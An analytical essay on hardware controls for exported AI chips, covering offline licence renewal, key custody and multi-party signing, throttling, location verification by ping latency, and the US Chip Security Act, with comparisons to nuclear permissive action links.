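| Licence and renewal | Stopped by a 3-day outage | Stopped by a 10-day outage | Average time left to a diverted chip | Renewals a year |
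|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, at expiry | 10% | 33% | 15 days | 12 |
| 30 days, 7 days early | None | 13% | 18.5 days | 16 |
| 14 days, 7 days early | None | 43% | 10.5 days | 52 |

Unlike a 30-day licence renewed at expiry, a 14-day licence renewed a week early keeps all chips running through a three-day outage. It also leaves less time to use a smuggled chip. But the issuer handles over four times as many renewals, and a ten-day outage stops more chips.

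The smuggler's remaining time starts to run only when the authority stops renewing the licence. If a theft goes unnoticed for two months, the smuggler may gain those two months as well by sending in false applications. Finding the theft sooner then matters more than shortening the licence by a week. In Petrie's firmware design, the licence counts only the time the chip is running, so a chip in storage uses up none of it.

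The percentages understate the effect on large training runs, which may need every chip at once. In a cluster of 10,000 chips with staggered 30-day licences, one licence expires about every four minutes, so if owners renew at expiry, an outage could interrupt the run almost immediately. If the whole cluster shared one expiry date, only one outage in ten would interrupt the run, but it would stop every chip. Early renewal protects the run under either arrangement.

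For the embedded off-switch, Petrie recommends licences that last long enough, for example several days, for the owner to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link or a storage device carried to the site. Petrie also calculates that if a million chips each had 1,000 blocks, and each block received two licences a day, the issuer would have to sign about 23,000 licences a second. A computer would have to sign them automatically, and it would need constant access to the signing key.

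### What the holder of the key can do

A blocking licence makes every chip depend on the licence's issuer. Petrie notes that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the issuing key would permanently disable the chips. In the embedded design, the manufacturer builds the matching public key into the circuit, so nobody can replace it later. In the 2024 design, a firmware update could replace the public key, but this lets the manufacturer, or anyone who steals its signing key, bypass the regulator.

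Anyone who steals a key can issue unlimited licences. Petrie recommends giving different batches of chips different keys, to limit the damage if a key is stolen or destroyed.

Nvidia has objected to any such mechanism. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that its chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. This argument is strongest against a remote command that turns chips off at once, which offline licensing does not have. To stop chips by taking the licence issuer offline, an attacker would have to keep it offline until the licences expired, which would give its operators time to repair it. A flaw in the licence check itself could still let an attacker stop chips sooner.

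The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares chip security mechanisms to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government a way to decrypt calls. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The article incorrectly describes the flaw as one that let outsiders in through the backdoor. Clipper is therefore better evidence that people will defeat a control they dislike than that criminals will take it over.

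The key holder could also use the licences as a threat. With 30-day licences renewed at expiry, a government that stopped issuing them to another country would turn off half of that country's licensed chips in 15 days. It would not have to attack anything, and it could resume issuing licences once it got what it wanted. A customer has to consider that possibility even if the current government promises never to do this.

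In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that Beijing had condemned the plan to put three chip measures into the US defence bill. These complaints show that a lock could cost Nvidia sales, but they don't show that a backdoor exists, because Beijing has its own reasons to oppose export controls.

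A blocking default gives some customers a reason to tamper with chips and others a reason to buy from a manufacturer that doesn't install locks. The earlier decision rule accounts for this with *w*, the share of blocked users who succeed elsewhere. If other manufacturers' chips are scarce or much slower, *w* is low and the lock prevents a lot. As the alternatives improve, the lock prevents less, while honest customers still face the risk of an outage.

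Older chips without locks are another alternative, at least for a while. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If every new chip had a lock and no old ones retired, locked chips would provide about 81% of that computing power after two years (1 − 2^(−24/10)). The remaining 19% would still be a large supply for a smuggler to buy from.

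### Locks on nuclear weapons

Designers of nuclear weapons have faced a more extreme version of this choice. A weapon must always work when the authorised leader orders its use, and must never work otherwise. A lock that fails closed helps prevent unauthorised use but can also block an authorised order, and a lock that fails open has the opposite effect.

From the 1960s, the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with code locks called permissive action links. A crew without the code can't arm the weapon. An enemy could therefore disable the weapons by killing the people who have the codes or cutting their communications. British missile submarines have no such lock, so a crew can launch without a code from the shore. Britain relies instead on procedures that require several officers to act together.

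Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the US Air Force had defeated a lock of this kind on its own Minuteman missiles by keeping the codes set to eight zeros until 1977. He said commanders worried more about a delay in wartime than about an unauthorised launch. The Air Force denied the claim in a statement to Congress that *Foreign Policy* reported in 2014, saying that nobody had ever used an all-zero code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Because Blair's account remains disputed, it is weak evidence that locks lead to workarounds, and the cases of machine guards and hospital barcodes are much better evidence.

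Chip licences have two disadvantages compared with nuclear locks. A crew needs the code only when it uses the weapon, whereas a chip needs a new approval every few weeks for years, so ordinary outages matter much more. A nuclear weapon is also normally kept under guard, while an attacker with a smuggled chip can take their time dismantling it.

But it is usually less important that a chip always works. A stopped training run mainly wastes money and time. Chips that support a hospital or an emergency service are closer to the nuclear case, because a failure to run can also kill people.

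### Dividing the key between several parties

To limit the key holder's power, the chip can require signatures from several parties. Suppose three organisations each hold a key, each is unavailable 1% of the time, and each has a 1% chance of losing its key to a thief. If these events are independent, the results are:

| Signatures required | Chance that no licence can be issued | Chance that thieves can issue licences |
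|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three signatures protects well against both failures. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests a similar rule, requiring perhaps two-thirds of the approved regulators to sign.

The rule also determines who can use licences as a threat. If all three holders must sign, any one of them can stop every chip. If only two must sign, it takes two holders acting together to stop the chips or to license them. Three agencies of the same government could act together, so making them the holders would protect against theft but not reassure a foreign customer.

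With only two parties, such as the United States and China, no signing rule can stop each from shutting down the other's chips and also stop each from licensing whatever it likes. If both must sign a licence, either can shut down the other's chips by refusing. Requiring only one signature prevents this but lets each license its own chips without limit. To get both protections, they would need a third party that both trust.

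*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes offline licensing as a "pause button" for governments or international bodies. A central authority would decide whether to renew licences based on current risks. The scheme is meant to let that authority deliberately stop many chips at once, but making this power easier to use in an emergency also makes it easier to misuse. A country that fears being singled out might accept a rule that lets the authority stop chips only if it stops everyone's together.

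### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

The licensing scheme in RAND's report would reduce a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for reducing a chip's capacity instead of shutting it down.

A chip at 1% speed can still report its faults, save unfinished work and request a licence, but it can't do much else. A chatbot that normally writes 50 words a second would write one every two seconds. For a hospital, this is nearly the same as a stoppage, while a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have the equivalent of 100 running at full speed.

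A milder limit leaves a smuggler with more computing power. At half speed, 20,000 chips do roughly the work of 10,000. Slowing every computation equally reduces harm and usefulness by the same share, so by the earlier reasoning on degraded modes, it can't be better than both allowing full use and blocking it.

Restricting the connections between chips is more promising. A large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but many ordinary services run on one chip or a few. RAND's report describes a "Fixed Set" of pre-approved chips that can communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with any others. If a licence expired, the chip could lose its fast connections and keep working alone. This would hinder a smuggler who wants to train a large model much more than a clinic that runs a small one, but it would do little against smugglers who only want to run small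 models. The current H100 has fast connections within a group of chips but does not restrict them in this way.

### Location checks that leave the chip running

A location check can use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip could be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km in total, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip is not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away.

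A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The check can confirm that a chip is in the right region but can't show that it has left, so it returns either "allow" or no verdict. A thief who extracted the chip's signing key could put a copy of it near the server and get a false confirmation.

Suppose a million exported chips each undergo one location check a week. Smugglers have diverted 1,000 of them, which never confirm their location, and 1% of the others miss any given check for innocent reasons. In the first week, about 11,000 chips fail to confirm their location, and only 9% of those are diverted. Blocking them all is worthwhile, under the basic rule from the section on expected losses, only if a diverted chip that keeps running does at least ten times as much harm as a legitimate chip that stops.

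If innocent misses are independent from week to week, only about 100 legitimate chips miss two checks in a row, alongside the 1,000 diverted ones. About 91% of the chips that miss both checks are then diverted. Real misses are less independent, since a chip in storage or behind a broken connection may miss every check for a month. That is a good reason to send somebody to inspect a chip before cutting it off.

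Nvidia already has some ability to see where chips are. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence, a tool announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee on 3 December that the company had deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Because customers run the tool themselves, it won't catch a smuggler who leaves it off unless someone treats missing reports as a warning.

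### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in US Congress in May 2025, would require checks of this kind for advanced AI chips exported from the United States. The original version gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification. Later versions allow a year and a wider choice of methods. The text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June covers chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Each chip must have a mechanism "that enables reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted it.

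That mechanism can be outside the chip. The bill's definition includes periodic inspections, certification by a US company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks by ping, a signal sent to the chip and back. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department chooses which of these to require and that one can be enough. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An owner who knows the date could move chips back for the day.

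The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require companies to tell the Commerce Department whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted a chip, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. A missing verdict would therefore have to be reported, but it would not be a reason to disable the chip. Without the waiting time, the department would receive all 11,000 of the first week's alerts in the example above.

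The bill also lets the Commerce Department require stronger mechanisms after a study due within two years. The department would then have up to two more years to impose them. Customers who fear a future off-switch may worry more about that clause than about the location check.

Supporters say the bill would make smuggling harder without much burden on honest buyers. An article in the Washington Examiner calls it a "measured approach" and notes that companies could use physical checks as well as software. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

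Nvidia may have been less doubtful in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Representative Bill Foster's interview with *MIT Technology Review*. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and has nothing from Nvidia in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Even if his account is accurate, a working location check could be easy to fool.

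The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three export-control bills, and that the text could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures had a good chance of becoming law, though negotiators could still change the wording.

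### Which chips should stop

For most chips, a location check that only reports is the better choice. Few of the chips that miss a check have been smuggled, and an inspection costs much less than turning off a legitimate data centre. Reporting also avoids creating an off switch that an attacker or a foreign government could use. But a report helps only if somebody acts on it. If inspectors can't enter the country where the chips are, the authority may learn how many chips it has lost but be unable to do anything about them.

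A blocking licence is easier to justify for chips sold to places with a high risk of smuggling, especially if the alternative is not to sell them at all, because the customer then gets a chip that might stop working instead of no chip. The seller can reduce the risk of a stoppage by renewing licences early, dividing keys between several parties and providing a way to deliver licences by hand. Chips that hospitals or emergency services depend on should also have a reserve licence, stored on site and valid for a few days. The firmware design allows this, but the main embedded design doesn't.

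The authority can also use the two checks together. If a licensed chip misses two location checks, the authority first asks the owner for an explanation and then sends an inspector. It refuses the next licence only if the owner can't produce the chip. A broken network connection therefore leads only to an inspection, while a stolen chip stops working within weeks. During an outage of the location service, the authority would keep renewing licences, because all the chips would miss their checks at once and this wouldn't be evidence of theft.
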